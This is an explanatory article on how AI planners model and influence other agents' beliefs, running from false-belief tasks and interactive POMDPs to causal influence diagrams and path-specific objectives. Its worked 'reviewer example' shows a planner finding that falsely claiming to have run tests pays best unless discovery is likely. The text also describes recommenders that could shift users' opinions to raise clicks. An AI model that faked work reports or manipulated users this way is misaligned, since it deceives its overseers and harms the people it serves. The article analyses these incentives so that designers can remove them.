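# Other minds as variables in planning: how AI systems model and act on the beliefs, trust and incentives of others

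## What it means to plan with another mind in the model

In both artificial intelligence and psychology, planning means using a model to predict the consequences of each available action, then comparing them to choose one. Many of those consequences depend on other agents. A good offer in a negotiation depends on what the other side will accept, and a car can merge only if somebody lets it in. An agent therefore does better in these situations if its model includes what the people and machines around it know, want and trust. The *planner* is the agent that chooses the action, and the *target* is the person or AI system whose mental state the planner models or tries to change.

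In *Social Planning for Trusted Autonomy*, Miller, Pearce and Sonenberg use the term "social planning" for automated planning with an explicit model of the humans involved, including their goals, intentions and beliefs. Their example is a self-driving car that is notified that a road is blocked. Finding another route is an ordinary planning problem. Deciding whether to mention the closure is a social one, because passengers who have not heard of it will not understand the detour, but those who met the same closure on the way out do not need to be told again.

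### States, actions, rewards and what the planner cannot see

The usual formal model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes the world at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent acts, and a *reward* is a number that scores the result against the agent's objective. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard treatment, in which the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the value of whatever state comes next multiplied by a discount factor between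 0 and 1. Because later states count, a planner will accept a lower reward now to reach a better position later.

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the true state. If part of the state is hidden, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that carry some information about the state. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, updates it after each observation, and uses it to choose an action. A *latent variable* is a quantity that the planner has to infer because nobody can observe it directly, such as another driver's attentiveness or a colleague's trust.

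The word "belief" causes confusion here because the technical literature uses it for the planner's own probability distribution over hidden states. When the target is a person, that person's beliefs are part of the hidden state, so the planner has a belief about beliefs. The target may also have beliefs about the planner, which leads to nested models of the "I think that you think" kind.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. The learner acts, receives reward, and comes to favour the actions that have led to reward, without being told which action is right. Some of these methods are model-based and others are model-free, a difference that matters a good deal when the world includes somebody else's mind. Model-based methods build a model of how the learner's actions change the world and use it to look ahead, while model-free methods learn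 only how much each action tends to be worth in each state.

A *language model* is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers by generating text piece by piece. Developers usually follow this training with reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic graders score the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *AI agent* now typically means a language model with access to tools such as a browser, a code editor or a mail account. It runs in a loop, acting, reading the result and acting again. A POMDP specifies the problem such an agent faces, but the agent need not contain anything that looks like one. Experiments are needed to find out how well language models handle that problem.

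### The false-belief task

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or explain what those others do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in work on animal behaviour. The best-known test of this ability is a short story for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look for her marble.

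The answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) explains that to reach it, one has to consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is, which is false because Anne moved the marble. The test uses a false belief because if Sally's belief were true, a child could answer correctly by reporting the marble's location without considering her mind. Children younger than four or five typically do report the real location.

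Passing the task is weaker evidence than it looks. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to answer correctly, and someone could apply that rule without attributing any belief to Sally. The child also only predicts how the story ends and takes no part in it.

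Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) base their argument in *Planning with Theory of Mind* on this second limitation. They note that psychologists have treated theory of mind mainly as a tool for prediction, and they compare this to saying that a theory of cooking is useful mostly for guessing what will come out of the kitchen. People also use their understanding of minds to change them, as when they teach, cheer someone up or try to make a good impression. Moore and colleagues call this capacity *planning theory of mind*, which means using a causal model of another's mental states to choose actions that change those states.

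An example from Ho and colleagues shows why planning with another mind in the model requires more than prediction. Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north, and she could do so using only a rule learned from watching him. Suppose, though, that she wants him to find the truck. She has noticed that he uses the building's south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his use of that door reliably predicts where he will go. Urging him to take the south door still wouldn't help, because he would walk out and turn north. Harold goes where he believes the truck is because he wants the food, and Grace can act on that belief, for example by telling him to look out of a south window.

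A predictive model gives the probability of one thing given that we observe another, whereas a causal model gives its probability if we bring the other about. For example, smoke is strong evidence of fire, but producing smoke does not start a fire.

A planner that models beliefs and desires can also find plans that a model built from past sequences of events would be unlikely to propose. Suppose Grace wants Harold to find a food truck without giving its location away to their officemate Luke. She tells Harold that there are free t-shirts in the south lot. Luke hears this and believes it too, but only Harold cares about t-shirts, so only Harold goes. Talk of t-shirts does not ordinarily lead anybody to a food truck, but Grace finds the plan by working out what each man would believe and what he would then do, given his desires.

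A person can influence a mind without having a model of it. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she likes it when he smiles, she may come to use the phrase more often without thinking about why it works. Ho and colleagues class this as habit and identify it with model-free reinforcement learning. Habit takes little computation, and they suppose that it covers much of everyday social life. The causal model is worth the extra computation when the goal or the circumstances are new. Their account is a hypothesis about human cognition, but the distinction also applies to machines. A system that receives reward for people's reactions can learn to produce those reactions without representing anyone's beliefs, so evidence that a system influences people is not enough to show that it plans to.

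### Three ways to treat another agent

A planner can treat another agent as a fixed part of the surroundings, as something to predict, or as something its actions can change.

Classical AI planning took an extreme form of the fixed view, assuming that the planner was the only actor in the world. Learning methods do something similar when they treat the other agent's behaviour as a constant part of the transition function. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues label this approach "ignore". It works well while the other agent's behaviour stays constant, and they use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how it fails. In this game, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the opponent cooperates at random a quarter of the time, the best policy is always to defect, and a learner that ignores the opponent as an agent can find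 it. If the opponent later switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, that policy is no longer the best one. The opponent now responds to each defection by defecting in the next round, and the learner has no way to represent that response.

To predict another agent, a planner needs a model of it. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define such a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the agent, such as its next action, its goals, its beliefs, or a broad class of behaviour like "aggressive". The planner then chooses its own action to suit the prediction. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes an experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles together with a robot avatar. In one condition, the robot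 worked out the best joint plan at the start and kept to its part whatever the person did. In another, it recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a target, and the teams finished significantly faster. A further version inferred which target the person was heading for and replanned before they got there. Even this last robot adapted to the person's choice without trying to change it.

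A planner that only predicts weighs its options using P(*b* | *h*), the probability that the target takes action *b* given the history so far, *h*. A planner that models its influence uses P(*b* | *h*, *a*), where *a* is an action the planner itself could take, so it forecasts the target's response to each candidate action separately.

Dragan observes that cars treating people as obstacles to avoid become so cautious that they may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. She and her collaborators instead modelled the human driver as someone who makes the best response to whatever the car does, and had the car account for that response when choosing its action. The car sometimes merged in front of people because the model predicted that they would slow down. At an intersection where it was better for the human to go first, it began to back up, which the human driver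 could read as a signal. In a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated people as obstacles, but that reward was the car's own, and the study does not show that the drivers were better off. Influence can also benefit the person being influenced. In another of Dragan's examples, a robot hands over a mug so that the grip that first feels natural is also comfortable when the person sets the mug down.

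Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, use the word "influence" only for robot behaviour that alters the human's strategy in a way that increases the robot's long-term reward. They criticise models like Dragan's for assuming that people will keep responding in the same way. For example, a driver might yield the first few times a car cuts in, but later speed up to close the gap. Sagheb and colleagues therefore treat the person's strategy as a hidden state that changes over time in response to the robot's actions, which puts their model in the same family as the POMDP. In user studies with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in a simulated car, robots using this approach maintained their influence over more than 25 repeated interactions better than robots using earlier methods. The samples are small,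 and the team was testing its own method.

A planner can treat different agents differently. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), each autonomous car plans its influence over a single human driver and takes the actions of all other drivers and autonomous cars as fixed, which keeps the calculation manageable. How a planner treats an agent is in this sense a modelling decision, and we can infer little from it about the agent itself.

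### The reviewer example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a planner has a plan that is worth 10 to it if a reviewer approves and nothing otherwise. It can submit the plan now, with a 0.4 probability of approval. It can first run real tests and report them, which raises the probability to 0.8 but subtracts 3 from its payoff whether or not the reviewer approves. Or it can falsely claim to have run the tests, which also raises the probability to 0.8 but subtracts only 1, for the effort of making the claim look right.

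| Action | Cost | Probability of approval | Expected value | Expected value if approval stayed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit now | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Run tests, then submit | 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Falsely claim tests, then submit | 1 | 0.8 | 7 | 3 |

The last column shows the problem for a planner that treats the reviewer as fixed, or that predicts the reviewer's decision without modelling its own effect on it. This planner assumes that nothing it does can change the 0.4, so it treats tests and claims alike as wasted expense and submits at once. The prediction can still help it decide whether to start. If the plan had cost 5 to prepare, an expected return of 4 would have been a reason not to. Once the planner models its effect on the reviewer, the other two options are worth more than submitting now, and the false claim is worth the most.

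The planner gains reward by raising a latent variable, the reviewer's confidence that the plan is sound. Tests and a false claim raise that confidence equally, but testing reduces the planner's payoff by 2 units more. Real tests might also show that the plan does not work, but the planner gains nothing from that knowledge because it is rewarded only for approval. If the reviewer discovers a false claim with probability *q*, discovery reduces the payoff by *L*, and the chance of approval stays the same, then the false claim is worth 7 − *qL*, and honest testing is worth more only when *qL* is greater than 2. A planner that stays honest under these terms does so because of the expected penalty, and it would switch to the false claim if a less watchful reviewer brought *qL* below 2.

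So the calculation alone does not distinguish informing from deceiving. The same is true of richer formalisms. Miller and colleagues describe a planning problem in which agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is present. They list possible goals, including sharing a secret with only some of the agents, deceiving a particular group, and having everyone share their secrets with everyone else. Grace's hint about the window and her story about the t-shirts are both planned to change what Harold believes, and both get him to his lunch. Ho and colleagues suggest that Harold's judgment of the lie will depend on whether he accepts that she meant to help him or thinks she was playing a prank.

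## How a planner represents another agent's beliefs

In the reviewer example, a single probability represented the reviewer's mind, which is enough for one decision about one submission. Over a longer interaction, the planner also has to track what the other agent has seen, what it believes as a result and what it will probably do next. An ordinary POMDP does not represent any of this. The planner has to treat the other agent's actions as random noise with fixed probabilities, which it cannot revise however long it watches.

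In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduce the *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP, which includes a model of the other agent in the planner's state. Each state is a pair (*s*, *m*), where *s* is a physical state of the world and *m* is a possible model of the other agent. The planner can observe neither part with certainty, so it keeps a probability distribution over the pairs. This lets it represent combinations such as "the road is blocked and the passenger doesn't know".

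The remaining parts resemble those of a POMDP, except that the next physical state and the planner's next observation depend on both agents' actions. The reward can depend on the whole pair, so a designer could reward the planner directly for what the target believes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow this but expect the reward to usually depend only on the physical state. In that case, the target's beliefs matter to the planner only because they affect what the target does.

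### Two kinds of model

A *subintentional* model predicts the target's actions without attributing beliefs or goals to it. The simplest gives every action the same probability. In fictitious play, the planner assumes that the target draws its actions from a fixed distribution and estimates that distribution. A finite state controller is more powerful because it switches between a few internal states as observations arrive. Tit-for-tat needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

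In an *intentional* model, the planner attributes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the target. The model consists of a belief and a *frame*, which covers everything else that bears on the target's choice: the actions open to it, what it can perceive, how its actions affect the world, what it wants and how it weighs rewards over time. To predict the target's next action, the planner solves the target's decision problem, starting from the belief it attributes to the target. Grace has a subintentional model of Harold when she notices that he uses the south door on certain days, and an intentional one when she works out where he will go from where he thinks the truck is.

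### Nesting levels

The target may be modelling the planner too. Its belief then covers the physical state and possible models of the planner, which contain beliefs about the target, and so on without end. No finite computation can handle the full hierarchy exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a chosen depth, the *nesting level*. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, build the levels from the bottom:

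- A level-0 belief is a probability distribution over physical states, with the other agent's actions treated as noise.
- A level-1 belief is a distribution over physical states combined with level-0 models of the other agent.
- A level-*l* belief is a distribution over physical states combined with level-(*l* − 1) models of the other agent.

In the reviewer example, a level-0 planner has beliefs about whether the plan is sound. At level 1, it also has beliefs about whether the reviewer thinks the plan is sound. At level 2, it can consider whether the reviewer suspects the planner already knows of a flaw. *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (Chen and Vasal, 2020) includes all the simpler models at each level, so a level-2 planner can remain unsure whether it faces a level-1 reasoner, a level-0 reasoner or somebody following a fixed rule.

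A planner at level *l* can still fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that adding levels never completely removes this problem. To do as well as possible against every opponent, an agent would have to model opponents that were modelling it, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result closely related to the halting problem.

### One belief update in the tiger game

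The standard illustration is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door has a payoff of 10, opening the tiger's door has a payoff of −100, and listening has a payoff of −1. A listener hears a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. In the two-agent version, each agent collects its own payoffs, but whenever either opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random for the next step. Each agent also hears a creak if the other opens a door and silence if it does not, with 90 per cent accuracy.

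Suppose the planner has no idea where the tiger is and knows that the target has no idea either. The planner listens, then updates its belief in two steps.

The planner first predicts what the target will do. With the tiger equally likely to be on either side, opening a door has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 100) = −45, so the target will listen as well. The tiger therefore stays where it is and the target hears a growl, but the planner cannot tell which side the target hears it from. A growl from the left raises the target's probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, and a growl from the right lowers it to 0.15. Because the growl is accurate with probability 0.85, the planner assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to the tiger being on the left and the target thinking it is probably there, and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the tiger being on the left and the target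 thinking it is probably on the right.

The second step is to correct the prediction using what the planner itself hears, in this case a growl from the left and no creak. The chance of hearing this is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. The planner multiplies each predicted probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to 1.

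| Tiger's position | Target's probability that it is on the left | Planner's probability before its own observation | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The first two rows add up to 0.85, the planner's new probability that the tiger is on the left. The first and third add up to 0.745, its probability that the target also thinks the tiger is more likely on the left. The planner has learned something about the target's belief without observing the target do anything, because both are listening to the same tiger. The silence added no information, since the planner had already worked out that the target would listen.

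Tracking the target's belief is useful because the planner's own information becomes worthless once the target opens a door. If the target has one move left and believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left door, it would still rather listen, since opening the right door would be worth (0.85 × 10) − (0.15 × 100) = −6.5. A second growl from the left would raise that probability to about 0.97, and opening the right door would then be worth about 6.7.

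Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this interactive planner with one that treats the target as noise, always giving it a 0.8 chance of listening and a 0.1 chance of opening each door. In a three-step game, the interactive planner starts with no information about the target's belief. After listening once, it puts the chance that the target will listen again at 0.966. If it hears a creak instead, it can infer that the tiger has probably moved and discard its earlier belief. The two planners do equally well in a one-step game. The interactive planner does better in a two-step game, but only because it accounts for how many moves the target has left. Modelling how the target's beliefs change starts to help at three steps, when there is time to act on the information.

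### Changing a belief through what the target observes

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent's actions in an I-POMDP do not directly change another agent's model, which they call the *model non-manipulability assumption*. Without it, the planner could set the target's belief directly, because an action in a POMDP can change any part of the state. With it, the planner can affect the target's belief only by changing what the target observes, and the target then updates its own belief. Under a companion assumption, agents also cannot observe each other's models directly.

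Suppose that the target holds belief *b* and takes action *c* while the planner takes action *a*, and that the physical state is then *s*′. The probability that the target ends up with belief *b*′ is

P(*b*′ | *b*, *s*′, *a*, *c*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*′, *a*, *c*),

where the sum runs over every observation *o* that would lead the target from *b* to *b*′. The planner's action matters in two ways. It can change the physical state, and it can change how likely the target is to observe one thing or another in that state.

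A planner can persuade another agent by choosing actions that make belief-changing observations likely, such as pointing at a window or making a claim. It can conceal something by acting where the other agent cannot see, or by making that agent's observations equally likely whether or not the thing is true. It can also interfere with the other agent's senses, for example by turning off a light or disabling a camera. These count as ordinary physical actions because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow the physical state to include whatever the senses depend on. Despite its name, their non-manipulability assumption permits lying and excludes only what they call "mind control".

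The assumption that a planner cannot directly change another agent's model also limits what the planner can change indirectly. The derivation of the belief update keeps the target's frame, which includes what the target wants, the same from one step to the next. The planner can therefore learn what the target wants but cannot change it. Models that treat trust as a hidden state, or the target as an agent that learns, have to add ways for the target's responses to change. The assumption can also fail between software agents, since an agent with permission to edit another's trained parameters can change that agent's model without showing it anything.

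The nesting level limits the kinds of persuasion a planner can reason about. A level-1 planner models a level-0 target, which treats the planner's actions as noise and does not consider the reasons for them. The planner can predict that reading a test report will make a reviewer more confident, but it needs level 2 to predict that the reviewer will discount the report because its author wants approval. At level 2, the target has its own model of the planner's beliefs and aims.

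Chen and Vasal describe indirect influence on beliefs as a form of information exchange, which they make explicit by having agents in a communication network send their neighbours messages that report an action, an observation or a belief. An agent that receives its neighbour's belief no longer needs to maintain a deep hierarchy of guesses about it. This saves a great deal of computation when agents collaborate, as theirs do. Relying on these messages would be unsafe if the sender gained from misreporting, and the receiver would then need the hierarchy again to decide how far to believe them.

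### The cost of deeper nesting

If the planner considers at most *M* models at each level, solving a level-*l* I-POMDP requires solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, three levels require about a thousand POMDPs, and even one can be very hard to solve. The beliefs are also hard to represent. In the tiger game, a level-1 belief is a curve over the probabilities that the target might hold. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves, and describing a curve of arbitrary shape can take any number of parameters.

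Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz approximate these beliefs by sampling. Their *interactive particle filter* replaces the full distribution with a set of guesses, or particles, such as "the tiger is on the left and the target's probability for the left is 0.5". For each particle, the program solves the target's decision problem to get an action, moves the physical state forward, and makes one copy for each observation the target might receive. It weights each copy by how likely the target's observation and the planner's own are, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights. At level 2, each particle contains a target whose belief is itself a set of particles, so the filter has to call itself to update that belief.

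With 500 particles in the tiger game, one update took 0.148 seconds at level 1 and 2 minutes 23 seconds at level 2. A method that evaluated the belief over a regular grid of points took about 22 seconds at level 1 and 35 minutes at level 2. The particle method slowed roughly a thousandfold between levels because the number of particles grows exponentially with depth. These times come from an old desktop processor and would be much shorter today, but faster hardware does not remove the exponential growth, and Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz acknowledge that large nesting levels remain intractable.

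Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, argue that these methods need such coarse approximations on larger problems that it may be better to simplify the problem itself. In their *I-POMDP Lite*, the planner is still uncertain about the world but assumes that the other agent sees everything, and that the other agent assumes the same of the planner. Each level of reasoning then requires solving an MDP instead of a POMDP, and the computation needed to predict the other agent grows only linearly with the number of levels. They prove, for the lowest level, that the error in the other agent's estimated values is small when that agent's belief is nearly certain and its sensors and actions are nearly reliable.

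I-POMDP Lite assumes that the target sees the true state, so the target has no false beliefs about it and the planner cannot represent Harold walking to the wrong car park. The planner can predict a well-informed competitor with little computation, but it cannot work out that telling the target something, or hiding something from it, would change what the target does.

### Inferring goals from actions

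So far the planner has known what the target wants. Often it does not, and has to infer this from behaviour. *Inverse planning* does so by running a planning model backwards. For each goal *g* that the target might have, the observer calculates how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the action it saw, *a*, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(*g* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*) P(*g*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bob is equally likely to want to help Alice or to hinder her. He picks up a block that she may need. If a helper would do this with probability 0.2 and a hinderer with probability 0.6, the probability that he is hindering her rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An I-POMDP does a similar calculation when the planner is unsure of the target's frame. Inverse planning alone does not determine how the observer should act on the inference. Its conclusions also depend on the planning model.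 If that model assumes efficient behaviour, the observer will mistake a lost person's poor route for an attempt to go somewhere else.

Bob's intentions are harder to infer if he does not know what Alice is trying to build, because he might take away a block she needs while trying to help. The observer then has to infer what Bob has inferred about Alice. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) uses this situation as a test. Alice wants to put together two particular blocks out of ten on a grid, which gives 45 possible goals, and Bob either helps or hinders her. An exact observer has to evaluate all 90 combinations of Alice's goal and Bob's intention by planning through each one.

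Jha and colleagues reduce this work by *amortising* it, which means doing much of the computation in advance. They train neural networks on simulated interactions to propose likely hypotheses at each level, then use the planning model to evaluate only those. Six hypotheses were enough to match the accuracy of exact inference. The network that proposed Alice's goal was right only about 17 per cent of the time on its own, but this was enough because the planning model checked its proposals. In a second test, which involved drivers at a junction who could not all see one another, nine hypotheses did nearly as well as the full 72.

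They also compared their method with a version of the machine theory-of-mind network that Rabinowitz and others introduced in 2018. That network was an early attempt to learn a model of other agents entirely from examples of their behaviour, without a planner or an explicit list of goals or beliefs. In the block game it was much less accurate than the nested method. At the junction, its accuracy fell as the cars came closer together, and it never correctly predicted that a driver would honk. Drivers in this simulation honk when they infer that another driver has not noticed a nearby car, so predicting a honk requires reasoning about what one driver thinks another has seen.

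The comparison favours the nested method, because Jha and colleagues used the same kind of nested reasoning to generate the behaviour of Bob and the drivers. Their results show that amortisation can greatly reduce the computation an I-POMDP needs without losing much accuracy, at least up to level 2, the deepest they tested, but not that people reason this way. The 2018 network is now mainly of historical interest, since research on learned theory of mind has largely moved to language models, which researchers do not have to train again for each small simulated world.

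### Planning around a person's false belief

A kitchen robot can often manage with something much simpler than a distribution over minds. In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami use one list of facts about the world and another of what the person believes about those facts. In their main example, a robot and a person cook pasta. The robot has to turn on the stove, the person has to fetch the pasta from another room, and either of them can salt the water. If the robot adds the salt while the person is away, the person may come back and add it again.

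The planner updates the second list using two rules. Some facts are *observable*, such as whether the stove is on, and the person learns these on entering the room. Others are *inferable*, such as whether the water contains salt, and the person learns these only by performing the relevant action or being present when the robot does. As with the non-manipulability assumption, the robot's actions affect the person's beliefs only through what the person can perceive.

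The robot corrects a false belief only if it is relevant. Favier and colleagues define a *relevant false belief* as one that changes what the person is likely to do next in the shared task, or the effects of doing it. To test for one, the planner predicts the person's next actions twice, once from the person's beliefs and once from the facts, and checks whether the results differ. The belief about the salt is relevant. If the robot also wipes the counter while the person is away, the person will be wrong about the counter, but nothing they do next depends on it, so the robot says nothing.

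When a false belief is relevant, the planner searches for the smallest set of facts the robot needs to tell the person. It also considers delaying the action, so that the robot adds the salt in front of the person when they return and the false belief never arises. People can still choose the order of their own steps, and the finished plan has a branch for each choice.

Favier and colleagues tested the planner on 1,536 computer-generated problems in three settings: cooking, packing boxes and servicing a car. It found a workable plan for every problem, whereas their earlier planner solved 18.7 per cent without specially written rules for handling false beliefs. More than 87.5 per cent of the problems involved a false belief, but only 72.6 per cent of the plans included communication. That share fell to 68.1 per cent when the robot could delay its actions. The planner can therefore identify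 many false beliefs that do not need correcting. The tests did not involve human participants, so they do not show whether people would find it helpful when the robot leaves a false belief uncorrected.

Because the model is so simple, the person in it either knows a fact or is wrong about it, and can never be unsure. An I-POMDP, by contrast, can represent an agent who believes there is a 0.6 chance that the salt is in the water. The model also assumes that the robot's own beliefs are always correct, and its test for relevance assumes that the robot and the person want the same meal. A robot that gained something from oversalted pasta could use the same test to find out which false belief to leave uncorrected.

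## Predicting a belief and having a reason to change it

The kitchen robot can track what the person believes without gaining from making any of those beliefs false. Whether it would gain depends on how its designers reward it, and on how its actions, the person's beliefs and the reward affect one another. Researchers map these connections with causal influence diagrams, which let designers look for unwanted incentives before training a system.

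### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph whose nodes are variables. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses. Any other arrow means that the first variable directly affects the second. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, and no arrows leave a utility node.

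In the reviewer example, the decision is to submit, test or make a false claim. Arrows run from the decision to its cost and to the reviewer's confidence. Confidence affects approval, and approval and cost determine the payoff. A separate function for each variable gives the numbers, which the diagram doesn't show.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used them to work out which variables a system with a given objective would benefit from observing or changing. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), researchers have since applied such models to deception, manipulation, recommenders that polarise their users, and systems that tamper with their own reward.

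### Control incentives

Under the 2019 paper's definition, an agent has an incentive to intervene on any variable that it would benefit from setting at will. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. The 2020 paper narrows the definition to variables that the agent's decision can affect. In its example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance because the decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer has no control incentive over it because putting the lecture online does not change who falls ill.

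The formal definition uses a hypothetical in which a decision has its usual effects except on one variable. Let *U*(*d*, *X*(*d*′)) be the agent's utility if it makes decision *d* but the variable *X* takes the value it would have had under a different decision, *d*′. The agent has a *control incentive* over *X* if, for every optimal decision *d*, there is some alternative *d*′ for which

E[*U*(*d*, *X*(*d*′))] ≠ E[*U*(*d*, *X*(*d*))].

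In the reviewer example, the planner's best decision is to make the false claim, which has a payoff of 7. If the planner made the claim but the reviewer's confidence stayed where it would have been after an immediate submission, the payoff would be (0.4 × 10) − 1 = 3. Because the two payoffs differ, the planner has a control incentive over the reviewer's confidence.

The diagram alone is often enough to rule out such an incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. The path is necessary because the decision must be able to change *X*, and changing *X* must be able to affect the utility. To prove the other direction, they take any diagram with such a path and construct a model in which each variable on the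 path copies the one before it. The utility then equals the decision, and the agent can affect its utility only by controlling *X*.

If the diagram is correct, there is therefore no incentive without a path, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, a report might raise a reviewer's confidence, but never enough to win approval. The path would exist, but the planner would gain nothing from using it. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It applies to more than one-off choices, because choosing a whole policy for an MDP counts as a single decision.

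### A recommender that earns reward from clicks

A content recommender uses a model of a user's original opinions to choose posts, and receives a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks.

Information about the user's original opinions is useful to the recommender, but it has no control incentive over them, because no post can change what the user thought beforehand. It may have a control incentive over the user's later opinions, because a path runs from the posts through those opinions to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the recommender could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the same risk, saying that such a system "changes you in a way that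 makes you more predictable".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recommender chooses two posts to show in sequence. The user clicks on any gardening post with probability 0.5. They click on a first angry political post with probability 0.3, but reading it makes them angrier, and they then click on a second with probability 0.9. Two gardening posts get 1.0 clicks on average, and two political posts get 1.2. The first political post gets fewer clicks on average than a gardening post would, so it is worth showing only because it makes the user more likely to click on the second.

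The designers can change what they reward, even though they cannot stop posts from affecting opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Two political posts are now worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and two gardening posts are still worth 1.0, so the recommender shows gardening. The user's later opinions no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no control incentive over them, but it still has a reason to find posts that this user would like.

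The redesign works only if the prediction concerns the original user. A model trained on ordinary browsing records would learn that people who have just read one angry post tend to click on the next, so using it would restore the incentive. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who have each seen a single post. They also warn that one variable can stand in for another. If the posts that excite people also tend to anger them, a recommender with an incentive to excite its users will often choose the same posts as one with an incentive to anger them.

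### Delicate state

It might seem simpler to reward the recommender for giving its users good opinions, but somebody would then have to write down which opinions are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it meets two conditions:

- It is *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for.
- It is *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily have bad outcomes.

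The main example is a person's political beliefs. There may be no acceptable way to rank them, or designers may not be trusted to do it. A state can also be subtle for practical reasons. The law may forbid anyone from trying to change it, as with the market price of an asset. Or the state may be the code that calculates the agent's reward, in which case an agent that altered the code could also remove the penalty for doing so.

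Leaving a delicate state out of the reward function does not protect it. The recommender rewarded for clicks has an incentive to influence users' opinions even though its reward doesn't include them, because opinions affect clicks. Farquhar and colleagues propose instead to remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate state. This is safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to cause harm through their side effects. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling.

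They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while subject to many competing influences. This hypothesis is hard to establish, because no number of harmless examples proves that a state is stable, and one harmful example is enough to show that it is unstable.

### Path-specific objectives

A *path-specific objective* gives the agent credit only for those effects of its action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. In ordinary training, an action *a* has the score E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))], where *Z* is the delicate state and develops as it really would after *a*. The path-specific score is

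E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))],

where *ā* is a default action. The agent's action has its normal effects on everything else, but the score is calculated as if the delicate state had developed as it would under the default. Since *Z*(*ā*) is the same whatever the agent does, the agent cannot raise its score by changing *Z*.

The designers have to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate it under a policy they trust, which they call a policy baseline. Designers who cannot simulate the whole system can use a rule for how the state tends to change by itself, or hold it at its current value. The redesigned recommender takes the last option by scoring every post against the user's original preferences.

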